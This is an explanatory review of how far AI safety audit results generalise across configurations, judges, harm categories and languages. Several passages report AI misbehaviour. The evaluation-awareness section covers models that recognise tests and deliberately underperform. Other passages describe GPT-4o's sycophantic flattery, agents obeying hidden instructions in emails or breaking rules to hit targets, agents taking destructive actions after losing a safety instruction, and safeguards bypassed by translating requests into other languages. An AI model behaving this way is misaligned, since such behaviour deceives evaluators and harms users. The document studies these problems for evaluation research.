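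Brennan's *Generalizability Theory*, a teaching module from 1992, describes an invented writing test in which each person answers three essay questions and two raters mark every answer. One investigator wants to know how well people write in general, and so treats the questions as a sample. The test's reliability is then 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that differences in people's marks contain no error. A second investigator cares only about those three questions and treats them as fixed, which raises the figure to 0.88. The increase comes from the narrower aim, not from a better test, and Brennan points out that the second investigator cannot logically infer anything about how people would do on other questions.

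NIST's *New Report* (2026), which introduces the agency's guide to statistical models for AI evaluation, draws a similar distinction for AI. It separates benchmark accuracy (a model's performance on the questions in a benchmark) from generalized accuracy (its performance on the wider universe of similar questions). In the guide's tests of 22 models on three benchmarks, the margins of error were wider for generalized accuracy, because each benchmark could have included different questions from that universe. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy still covers only questions like those in the benchmark, so it doesn't estimate performance on other kinds of requests.

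The statistical model can also split the variation in results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. On average, the models NIST used as an example scored about 83% on two reasoning tasks. Their results varied mostly between questions on one task, and mostly between attempts at the same question on the other. Two audits with the same failure rate could differ in the same way. If a product always fails on a few goals and never on the rest, the auditor needs to test more goals to estimate the rate precisely. If it fails occasionally on all of them, repeating the same goals helps more.

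Configurations raise the same problem as questions, in a sharper form, because many audits test only one per product. Suppose the failure rates of a product's configurations vary around their average with a standard deviation σ. An auditor picks one configuration at random, runs n independent trials and observes a failure rate r. As an estimate of the average over all configurations, r has

standard error = √(σ² + r(1 − r)/n)

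More trials shrink the second term but not the first. The table assumes a failure rate of 30% and a σ of 10 percentage points.

| Design | Standard error for the configurations tested | Standard error for configurations in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 configuration, 6,000 prompts | 0.6 points | 10.0 points |
| 1 configuration, 60,000 prompts | 0.2 points | 10.0 points |
| 10 configurations, 600 prompts each | 0.6 points | 3.2 points |
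| 100 configurations, 60 prompts each | 0.6 points | 1.2 points |

The first auditor could publish a result of 30%, give or take about 1.2 points, and be right about the configuration tested. For the product in general, the margin of error would be about 20 points. The auditor couldn't calculate that margin, because 6,000 results from one configuration are compatible with a σ of zero or of 30 points.

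Testing a few configurations is better than testing one, but it may still not isolate the effect of each part. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026) study this problem in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, using experiments on small loans in several countries. To predict the effect in Bosnia from six other countries, they have at most five independent comparisons between countries, but their model of the lending environment has nine terms. More borrowers in each country would make each national result more precise but would not add comparisons between countries.

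ChatGPT's failure rate dropped from 62% through the API to 38% in the app, which is a small case of the same problem. The app differs in both its smaller model and its safeguards, so comparing the two configurations cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the safeguards. Boyarsky and colleagues suggest stating an assumption and working out the range it allows. If the two effects simply add up, and neither can move the rate by more than 30 percentage points in either direction, the smaller model would fail between 32% and 68% of the time through the API. A tighter assumption would narrow the range, but more trials on the same two configurations would only estimate its ends more precisely. Boyarsky and colleagues recommend adding assumptions one at a time so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on each.

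A test result can also depend on which judges are sampled. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three language models judge 141 answers from four models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result, disagreement between judges on particular answers for another 16.7%, and the wording of the prompts for less than 0.5%. In Messing's simulations, ordinary 95% confidence intervals missed the true value more often as the number of items grew, because the intervals narrowed while the error from the choice of judge and prompt stayed the same size. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) likewise concludes that when judges favour different systems, only extra judges help, not extra test items.

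Estimates of this kind of variation are unstable when there are few conditions. Shavelson and Webb call this the Achilles heel of generalizability theory, and cite simulations in which stable estimates needed at least eight conditions of each kind. Messing's percentages come from three judges, so they are better evidence that judges matter than of how much they matter. The Canadian audit tested seven configurations across four products, with only one to three goals for each harm.

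Treating test conditions as a sample also faces an old objection. In 1965 the psychologist Jane Loevinger pointed out that experts almost always choose test items, and that nobody can draw at random from a population that can't be listed. On this view, every condition is fixed and a test result applies only to the items tested. Shavelson and Webb answer with exchangeability, an idea they take from the statistician Bruno de Finetti. Conditions can count as a sample, even if nobody drew them at random, as long as swapping them for untested ones would not change the expected result.

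Exchangeability is a demanding requirement for audits, and some conditions meet it more easily than others. Two wordings of the same harmful request are probably exchangeable, unless one of them is a deliberate attack. An auditor's goals are probably not exchangeable with real users' requests, because the auditor picks goals that are severe or that a law lists. ChatGPT and Claude did so differently in the Canadian audit that they are clearly not exchangeable, so their average result can't be used to predict how a third product would do.

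### Whether safety is a general disposition

This would matter much less if safety were a general disposition, like caution in a person, because h(x) would then be roughly the same for every request. Since the weights average 1 over the test mix, they would make little difference, and any sample of requests would do.

Claude's API failed in one of 60 trials across six harm categories and two languages. It seems unlikely that Anthropic had trained the model separately against each of the ten goals, so the model has probably learned something broader. An auditor could therefore reasonably expect the model to refuse many harmful requests that nobody has tried.

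Kaur argues that such a record does not by itself show that a model is safe in general. She distinguishes behavioural safety, where a model refuses particular wordings of a request, from structural safety, where it tends to avoid the harm however someone asks for it. A model can have the first without the second. Attackers have got past refusals by asking for the same harm in the past tense, in another language, in code or in a role-play. Kaur therefore treats a good benchmark result as evidence of structural safety only insofar as the model also holds up against reworded requests and unfamiliar attacks.

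The Canadian audit offers a second kind of evidence. A model with a general disposition could still fail more often on some goals than on others, since some are easier to achieve with any chatbot. But a general disposition is harder to reconcile with failure rates that move in opposite directions. Between two versions of Gemini, failures on self-harm fell while failures on bullying rose. If Google had simply made the model more or less cautious, both should have moved the same way. The numbers are small, so they cast doubt on a general disposition but don't rule one out.

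Each model probably has a general tendency but departs from it on particular harms. Generalizability theory can be used to measure how much each contributes. In Brennan's writing test, general writing ability has a variance of 0.25, and people's tendency to do better on some questions than on others has a variance of 0.15. An auditor with enough products, and enough goals in each harm category, could make the same calculation for safety. If the general part were much larger, results would carry over well to untested harms. Until someone makes that calculation, the disposition argument supports rough expectations, such as that Claude will continue to refuse more often than Gemini, but not a particular failure rate for an untested harm.

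### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It casts doubt on the sceptical argument's unstated assumption that a model treats a request the same way whether it comes from a tester or a user. If that assumption is false, an auditor could match the real mix of requests perfectly and still get the wrong failure rate.

Suppose a model recognises a share d of the trials and never fails in those, but fails at a rate b when it notices nothing. Then

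measured failure rate = (1 − d) × b

If the model recognises 90% of the trials as tests, b is ten times the measured rate, so a ceiling of 0.57% becomes 5.7%. This is the same correction as a weight of 10, because requests that don't look like tests make up 10% of the trials and, we assume, all of real use. If the model recognises every trial, the results put no limit on b.

Auditors can reduce the problem by writing more realistic prompts, but only if the prompts are what reveal the test. A model might also notice that an account has no history, that a tool returns implausible results or that the user never makes a typing mistake. These clues come from the setting, so reweighting the prompts won't correct for them.

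Extra trials may not help either. Kaur warns that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. She considers a model that detects a test and adopts a single policy for all of it. Every trial then reflects that policy, so a thousand more would show little about what the model would do otherwise. As a safeguard, testers commonly try their method first on a reference model that they know can produce the harmful output. Kaur adds that the method may work on that model and still miss the same capability in one that recognises the test and behaves differently.

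Steel and colleagues mention that models may recognise a test as one reason to read their results as a lower bound. This follows only if recognition makes a model more careful. A model might instead take an implausible scenario for an exercise and comply because it expects nobody to be hurt, in which case the audit would overstate the danger. Auditors can look for an effect by running the same harmful requests in more and less realistic settings. If the failure rates differ, the cause could be recognition or the change of setting itself. If the rates are equal, the model may have ignored the signs of a test, or it may have recognised both versions as tests.

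## Harm categories: what a fixed list leaves out

No formula can extend an audit's failure rate to requests that had no chance of being in the test. Many requests are left out because they involve a harm the auditors never listed. Audit results can also be misleading for harms on the list. Auditors may test a broad category with one narrow kind of request, or report an average in which one category's improvement cancels out another's decline. Developers may also have trained the product specifically against the harms they expect auditors to test.

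### Where the lists come from

Steel and colleagues took their harm categories from a bill. Most benchmark designers have instead drawn on company policies, earlier benchmarks or their own judgement. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has 12 hazard categories, which a working group chose by consensus (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). Anyone could join the group, but most members were researchers and engineers. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, based their 37 behaviours on reported incidents, red-teaming experience and the research literature.

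The harms on a list depend partly on its source. A company's usage policy sets out what users may not do, so a list based on it will mostly contain things a malicious user might ask for. Such a list is a poor guide to harms a chatbot might do to someone who means well.

In *AIR-BENCH 2024*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured how much the lists differ by checking which of 45 risk categories appeared in three leading benchmarks. The categories come from AIR 2024, a catalogue of 314 specific risks that combines eight government documents from the European Union, the United States and China with 16 policies from nine companies.

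| Benchmark | Main sources of its categories | AIR 2024 categories covered |
|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI | OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies | 23 of 45 (51%) |
| HarmBench | Four company policies, research on misuse | 12 of 45 (27%) |
| SALAD-Bench | Eight earlier benchmarks | 32 of 45 (71%) |

Twenty-one of the 45 categories appeared in at most one of the three benchmarks. All three omitted discrimination, discouraging people from voting, and automated decisions about matters such as loans. When Zeng and colleagues asked 22 models to decide whether a fictional applicant qualified for credit, most gave a decision without warning against relying on it. The three benchmarks also omitted non-consensual nudity, a weak point for several products in the Canadian audit two years later.

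The mapping shows whether a benchmark includes a category but doesn't measure how well the benchmark tests it. In a shorter version of the paper, Zeng and colleagues note that AIR 2024 covers only three jurisdictions, probably gives too little weight to risks that matter elsewhere, and needs updating as policies change.

In a larger review first posted in January 2026, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) sorted 210 benchmarks by how well people understood the risks in advance. Of these, 170 (81%) tested only known risks that the designers had defined beforehand. Another 33 tested new ways to trigger known risks, for example by automatically varying the prompts. Five covered problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning but that safety researchers rarely test, such as how a model behaves on data unlike its training data.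 Only two were designed to find failures that nobody had foreseen.

A benchmark is a fixed set of items, and it is hard to write an item for an unforeseen harm, so the 81% is less damning than it sounds. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) explicitly stated which risks they covered, which is a more avoidable fault. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indicative rather than precise.

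### A missing category: the flattering GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model was sycophantic, or too eager to please. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage and started restoring the previous version the next day.

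A few days later, OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) why it had missed the problem. Before the launch it had run automated tests, asked experts to try the model, and given it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to two versions, but none of the launch tests tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.

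OpenAI's Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk for a while, and researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, though an outsider who read the Model Spec could easily have assumed it did.

Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the automated tests and the A/B test looked good. It later called that decision wrong. The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI judges such tests partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added as a training signal, so a model that had learned to win approval would tend to do well.

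OpenAI gives no figures for how often the model behaved this way or how many people it harmed. A sycophancy test might not have stopped the launch, since the company overrode its testers' doubts. Still, the case shows that a model can do well on a developer's listed tests and then prove unacceptable within days because of a fault the developer's own rules describe.

### Categories that auditors test too narrowly

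AILuminate's category for specialised advice includes health, but the benchmark's judges don't check whether the advice is correct. An answer passes if it contains a disclaimer, such as a suggestion to consult a professional. A chatbot could therefore give dangerously wrong medical advice and still get a perfect grade in this category, as long as it added the disclaimer. Ghosh and colleagues state that the benchmark does not cover inaccurate medical advice, but someone who sees only the category's name and grade would not know that.

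The same problem affects tests of agents, systems in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reviewed 40 benchmarks in May 2026. Seven focus on risks from an agent's memory, but they concentrate on attacks, such as planting false information in the memory. None tests what happens when an agent forgets a safety instruction in ordinary use. For example, a user might tell an agent to ask before deleting anything. Once the conversation becomes too long for the model to process, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary that may omit the instruction. Li and colleagues cite real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions, with no attacker involved.

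The 40 benchmarks have similar gaps in other areas. The three that cover harm to an agent's surroundings deal almost entirely with household robots. None of the 40 focuses mainly on robustness, which includes whether an agent behaves equally safely when someone words the same request differently.

A test may measure something other than the harm in its name. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. One was BBQ, a set of questions meant to reveal social bias. The ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to the rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests, so a model may score well on BBQ largely because it reasons well. But as Desai and colleagues point out, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

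Benchmarks can also be too narrow in the form of conversation they test. Yu and colleagues found that 68% of the benchmarks they reviewed used a single message and a single answer. Such tests can't detect harms of any category that build up over a long conversation.

### Averages that hide opposite movements

In the Canadian audit, Gemini's overall failure rate barely changed between two versions, although failures on self-harm fell and failures on bullying rose. Making a model more cautious can also improve one result while worsening another. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that models that did better on HarmBench, which scores models on refusing harmful requests, usually did worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which scores them on answering harmless requests that look harmful. The correlation was about −0.7, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship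 and 0 is none.

Suppose a model refuses 70% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, and an update changes these figures to 90% and 60%. The average is 75% both times, but users would notice a large difference.

Averages can also hide differences between products. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four agent benchmarks. The table gives the unsafe rates of three models on three of those benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks for its user. AgentDojo tests whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in data it reads, such as emails. ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks rules to meet a performance target.

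| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 12% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 67% |

Grok was the least safe of the models on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the safest on AgentDojo. A company whose agents read a lot of email from strangers might reasonably choose a different model from one that worries about misuse by its own users.

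Across all four benchmarks, Li and colleagues measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when the rankings are identical. They got 0.10. For four rankings, this corresponds to an average correlation of about

(4 × 0.10 − 1) / (4 − 1) = −0.2

The benchmarks thus showed no sign of agreeing on which models are safer. But this evidence is limited, because only 11 models had complete results and ten of the 12 models tested on the fourth benchmark, InjecAgent, never failed, which leaves little basis for ranking them.

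### Tuning a product to a known test

A developer who knows which harms auditors will test can train a model to refuse requests involving those harms and do nothing about the rest. Suppose half of the harmful requests a product receives are of kinds the audit tests, and the product fails on 20% of both the tested and the untested kinds. If the developer cuts the failure rate on the tested kinds to 2%, the audit will show a tenfold improvement, but the failure rate over all harmful requests will fall only to 11%.

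MLCommons designed AILuminate to discourage developers from tuning their products to the test. The benchmark has 24,000 prompts, half for developers to practise on and half for official grading. MLCommons keeps the official half secret and has reserve prompts it can swap in to check whether a product does well only on the old ones. It also keeps its judge models secret, because a developer could otherwise use them as a filter and get a perfect score without a perfectly safe product. Its rules forbid developers from analysing the topics in the hazard categories and tuning a product to refuse questions about them. Breaking the rules can lead to a permanent ban.

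These precautions don't show that any developer has cheated. Keeping the prompts secret makes it harder to train on particular wordings, but the 12 categories are public, so a developer can still put all its effort into those. It may do so without any dishonest intent, simply because it gives priority to the harms it expects regulators to check.

### Gaikwad's argument about automated testing

Several studies have found that automated red teaming finds more failures than human testers do, and at lower cost. Some readers conclude that human testers are becoming unnecessary. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, replies that these contests take place within a list of harms that somebody fixed in advance. His argument has three claims:

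1. A list of harms reflects the people who wrote it. At present that mostly means English, American and British law, and Western institutions.
2. A test built from a list rarely turns up harms that the list omits.
3. Automation inside the list cannot extend it. An automated attacker can vary its prompts and search the known categories ever more thoroughly, but noticing that a category is missing usually takes familiarity with the place where the harm occurs.

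Gaikwad supports this with two precedents. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems mainly by their mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson studied fraud at cash machines and found that criminals exploited faulty installations and careless procedures, and almost never broke the mathematics. Researchers with other backgrounds later discovered further kinds of attack that decades of better automated code-breaking had not produced, such as working out a secret key from how long a device takes to compute.

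The other precedent comes from medicine. From 1977 to 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials. A trial could produce sound results for the men who took part but little evidence of how the drug would affect women.

There is good evidence that lists of harms reflect the people who make them. AILuminate's writers came from many countries but, according to Ghosh and colleagues, worked in American English and followed US cultural norms.

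Gaikwad's evidence that tests miss unlisted harms is less direct. Much of it concerns languages, including his own experiment, which translated requests from HarmBench and so tested harms already on a list. The GPT-4o case supports him better, because the structured tests missed the model's sycophancy while some people trying it out informally sensed that something was wrong.

The claim about automation is the most doubtful. It is nearly true by definition of a program that scores itself against fixed categories, but not all automated testing works that way. One of the two benchmarks that Yu and colleagues credit with finding unforeseen risks used language models to write the tests. Petri, an open-source auditing tool, uses a model to generate conversations that test for worrying behaviour. It is harder to say whether such tools can detect a harm specific to a culture their makers don't know,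 which is the question that matters most for Gaikwad's argument.

He names three findings that would count against his view. The first is that an automated attacker using an English-centred list finds harms specific to non-Western settings as often as local testers do. The second is that the harms English benchmarks miss are spread randomly across languages and countries. The third is that incident reporting picks up harms in other languages as fast as harms in English.

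### Adding to a list and keeping it fixed

However, a list of harms can grow. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and said that it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a launch. Petrova and Burden built their 904 test scenarios partly from documented incidents and partly with the Petri software, and people reviewed all of its output.

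Gaikwad accepts that incident reports help but doubts that they will cover everyone. Incident databases rely mainly on news in English, so a harm to people whom English-language journalists rarely write about may never enter them. Faster updates would then improve protection against the harms developers already hear about. Incident reports also come only after an incident has happened. Open-ended auditing can in principle find a harm before release. But Petrova and Burden still sorted their scenarios under 37 behaviours they had chosen, and they say their process may miss failures that emerge only in real use.

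Another reply is that a list has to stay fixed for results to be comparable over time. If auditors change the list between two tests, they can't tell how much of a change in the failure rate comes from the product. Steel and colleagues could see how failures had shifted between two versions of Gemini only because they gave both the same goals. MLCommons handles this by numbering the versions of its benchmark and requiring companies to say which version a result comes from and to label results from retired versions as obsolete.

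The two replies are compatible. Gaikwad himself suggests measuring how thoroughly testers search a stated list separately from how quickly they find categories that nobody had listed. A fixed list works well for measuring thoroughness, but a good result on it should not be treated as evidence of how quickly testers find unlisted categories.

### Whether one category predicts another

Gaps in a list of harms would matter much less if a product's results on listed harms predicted its results on unlisted ones. In 2026, several groups tested many models on many kinds of harm to see whether the same models did well on all of them.

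Petrova and Burden found the clearest pattern when they tested 24 models on their 37 behaviours. The single underlying score that best explained the differences between models accounted for 60% of them. The average correlation between two behaviours was 0.54, and only self-preservation went slightly against the general trend. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) also reports that performance in one of its 18 harm categories predicted performance in others, although the hardest categories differed between models. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) likewise attributes much of the variation in 33 alignment tests to a few common factors.

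Other studies found that safety scores had much less in common. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and needed three separate factors, which together explained 77% of the variation, compared with 47% for a single factor. How strictly a model refused harmful requests was almost unrelated to how truthful it was. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a median correlation of only 0.22 between agent-safety benchmarks and considered this too low to infer a common safety factor. Desai and colleagues found that correlations were often weak even between benchmarks meant to measure the same aspect of safety.

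Differences in method probably explain part of the disagreement. Petrova and Burden used one scoring scale and one judge model for every behaviour, whereas the benchmarks in the other studies came from many teams. Desai and colleagues found that tests with the same format sometimes agreed more closely than tests of the same concept, so a shared format could make behaviours look more alike than they are. General ability may also play a part, since it accounted for about half of the variation in Petrova and Burden's general score among the 19 models for which they had a measure of capability. Developers also often train against many harms at once, which would produce correlations among the harms they know about, but not necessarily with the ones they have overlooked.

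Even a fairly high correlation is a weak basis for prediction. If two scores have a correlation of r, knowing one reduces the typical error in predicting the other by

1 − √(1 − r²)

| Results compared | Correlation | Reduction in prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two tests of refusing harmful requests | 0.89 | 54% |
| Two of Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviours, on average | 0.54 | 16% |
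| Two agent-safety benchmarks, median | 0.22 | 2% |
| Refusal strictness and truthfulness | 0.01 | 0% |

An auditor can therefore usefully guess how a model will respond to another openly harmful request, but can say much less about a different kind of harm. A correlation also indicates only which models tend to do better than others, not how often they fail. The 24 models in Petrova and Burden's study averaged 4.65 out of 5 on refusing to produce harmful content and only 2.56 on protecting privacy. Someone who had seen only the refusal scores could have ranked the models on privacy better than chance, but would have had no reason to expect most of them to do badly.

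## Languages: why safety in one does not show safety in another

An audit in English and French gives no failure rate for Punjabi. Anyone who applies its results to Punjabi speakers assumes that the product handles a request in much the same way in any language. Most research material is in English, which limits how far researchers have tested that assumption. In *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 survey of safety datasets in which 78.5% were in English only. They reviewed 43 studies from 2021 to 2025 that went beyond English. The datasets in those studies included 111 languages, but Chinese appeared in 22 of them and French in 19, while Burmese and Tagalog appeared in one each.

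Many of these datasets are translations of English prompts. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024), for example, introduced M-ALERT, a five-language version of an English benchmark. Translation gives researchers the same requests in every language, which makes failure rates easy to compare. But a difference between two rates can come from the translation or the judge as well as from the product.

### Why failure rates differ between languages

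Developers do most of their safety training in English. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry briefing, such training is rare in other languages and is limited to a few with plenty of digital text. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) measured refusals by three small open models in 23 languages, which they grouped by their share of a large archive of web pages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten languages with the largest shares, which include English and French, but only 43.9% in the six with the smallest, which include Swahili and Yoruba.

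The models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones in the poorly resourced languages, but the signal was weaker and less often led to a refusal. In many cases, the model answered even though its internal activity had marked the request as harmful. Not every answer was harmful, since a small model may reply with nonsense instead.

Filters can fail in some languages too. The Frontier Model Forum considers it unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from models, filters or both, and recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages. The tests used harmless messages that resemble hate speech, such as someone quoting an insult to object to it, and hateful messages without slurs or insults. The table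 gives the results for a list of offensive words and for Qwen3Guard 8B, a model built to screen chatbot conversations.

| Language | Word list: harmless flagged | Word list: hateful missed | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53% | 61% | 26% | 9% |
| French | 21% | 74% | 30% | 12% |
| Arabic | 4% | 100% | 29% | 63% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0% | 100% | 20% | 77% |

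The word list matched nothing in the Hindi messages because its Hindi entries are in Hindi script. Someone who counted only false alarms would think the list treated Hindi and Arabic speakers best. Qwen3Guard's developers report that it covers 119 languages, but it missed most of the hateful messages in two of these four languages. Qwen3Guard was not designed to moderate hate speech, so the figures don't show how often a chatbot's filter would fail. Two of the three researchers also work for a company that sells moderation software.

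Gaikwad points out that translating prompts drops slang, local euphemisms, religious and political references, and the mixing of languages, all of which real attackers use. Translated prompts also can't cover harms that have no English counterpart, such as fraud built on South Korea's lump-sum housing deposits, an example from *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026). A poor translation could raise or lower the failure rate. Odd wording may get a request past safeguards that would catch a native speaker's version, or it may leave the model unable to work out what the user wants.

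Language-model judges also make more errors in some languages than in others. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government testers compared a judge with human annotators in ten languages. The two disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 8.3% in French, but on no more than 5% in English. They disagreed most often when the tested model gave a warning followed by the harmful content, and the judge rated the answer acceptable.

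Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested whether six model judges gave the same verdicts on 356 answers in English and in five machine translations. They measured each judge's consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For requests about violence and similar harms, the judges' alphas on whether an answer was safe ranged from 0.37 to 0.80. For financial advice and similar subjects, they ranged from 0.09 to 0.58, excluding one judge that called everything safe. The judge with an alpha of 0.09 gave matching verdicts about 99% of the time, but only because it called nearly every answer safe. No human labelled the answers, so the study can't show which of two conflicting verdicts was right.

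Published figures on how well model judges agree with experts can hide differences between languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes one study that reported a correlation of 0.948 between model judges and experts, but only for its two languages combined.

Finally, a model may be too weak in a language to give harmful answers. Choi and colleagues tested 27 models built for particular countries and counted irrelevant or incoherent answers separately from refusals. Seven had attack success rates below 35%, and four of those gave more irrelevant or incoherent answers than refusals. Such a model may become more dangerous as its command of the language improves.

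### How a weak model and a poor judge distort the rate

A model's weakness in a language can only lower its measured failure rate, but a judge's errors can raise or lower it. Suppose a model can answer every harmful request in English and complies with 20% of them. If the English judge makes no mistakes, the measured failure rate in English is 20%. In a second language, the model complies with 40% of the harmful requests it is able to answer.

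| Situation in the second language | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|
| The model can answer every request; the judge is accurate | 40% |
| The model can answer half the requests; the judge is accurate | 20% |
| The model can answer half; the judge wrongly flags 15% of safe answers | 32% |
| The model can answer half; the judge misses 40% of unsafe answers | 12% |

In the second row, the two languages appear equally safe, although the model is twice as likely to comply with a harmful request it can answer in the second language. The judge's false alarms partly cancel the effect of the model's weakness in that language, as in the third row, while missed harm adds to it and makes the second language look safer than English. The joint exercise found more missed harm than false alarms, so auditors can't rely on a judge's errors to offset a model's weakness.

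### Gaikwad's experiment

Gaikwad used a translation model to translate 100 HarmBench requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. He sent the English originals and the translations to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and had an even smaller safety model, Llama-Guard-3-1B, judge the answers. He then dropped the 25 requests about copyright because they measured ability rather than safety. The model could reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba.

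The model gave no unsafe answers to the remaining 75 requests in English. In the other five languages it gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts (9.3%), five to eight in each language. If the true rates were equal, the probability of a gap this large would be 0.0013 (Fisher's exact test).

That calculation treats the 375 prompts as independent, but they are the same 75 requests in five languages, so one badly handled request could count five times. Comparing each language with English request by request avoids this. English had no failures, so every difference is a failure in the other language. If failures were equally likely in both languages, the probability of all k differences going that way would be 0.5ᵏ, which is 0.4% for Swahili and for Bengali (eight failures each) and 3% for Tagalog (five). Chance is therefore still an unlikely explanation, although the five comparisons use the same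 requests and so are not independent confirmations.

Possible errors by the judge, Llama-Guard, are a bigger worry. If it wrongly flagged about one safe answer in eleven in these languages and none in English, those errors alone would produce the whole gap, even if every answer were safe. Gaikwad acknowledges that he did not test for judge error and that no Yoruba speaker verified the six flagged answers behind his highest Yoruba figure.

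Gaikwad partly checked the translations. Keeping only the prompts on which two translation systems roughly agreed changed the rates by at most 2.4 percentage points, though both systems could have lost the same slang. He reads his figures as a lower bound because properly localised prompts would probably get past the safeguards more often. That is plausible, but any false alarms by the judge would have raised the measured rates, so the true rates could also be lower than he found.

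In 2023, another team bypassed GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time by translating requests into low-resource languages. Gaikwad's rates were much lower, which he suggests is due to two more years of multilingual training. But the two studies used different models and methods, so comparing them gives only weak evidence of progress.

### Tests with more languages, speech and tools

The joint exercise used human verdicts for its main results, so it avoids the largest doubt about Gaikwad's results. Institutes from eight countries and the European Union tested two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on requests about privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime, and on attempts to override the models' instructions. The report appeared in January 2026, but the testing probably finished by mid-2025.

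On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The acceptable rate was slightly lower in most other languages than in English, and all were within about 10 to 15 points of the English rate. The gap depended on the type of harm. Safeguards were weakest against attempts to override instructions, and only about half the answers to these were acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Swahili for at least one model. On privacy, the English rate was below that of the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

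Answers had to be relevant as well as safe to count as acceptable, so some of the gap may reflect poor language skills rather than unsafe answers. The testers also ran the test only once per language and used few annotators.

For *RedVox*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) had volunteers make voice recordings of harmful and stereotyping requests in English, French, Italian, Spanish and German. Some requests came from M-ALERT, and the researchers asked the volunteers to correct its translations. Eight models that accept speech gave unsafe answers 5.1% of the time in English and 10.0% in the other four languages. The English set contained about twice as many different requests, so the two figures aren't based on exactly the same material.

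Open models accounted for most of the gap between languages. Voxtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, gave unsafe answers to 28% of requests in French and Spanish, about 15 points more than in English. The three commercial models each gave unsafe answers to at most 3.1% of requests overall. But in 9.9% of cases, one of them, GPT-realtime-2, gave a harmless answer only because it misunderstood the request. Savoldi and colleagues found that the developers of only three of 38 speech models reported any safety test in a language other than English.

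The language of a request can also affect what a model does before it answers. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, gave ten models harmful requests that each included a link to a helpful web page. A model could decline the request or use a tool to open the page. The models opened the page for 46.9% of the English requests and, on average, 67.4% of the same requests in six other languages.

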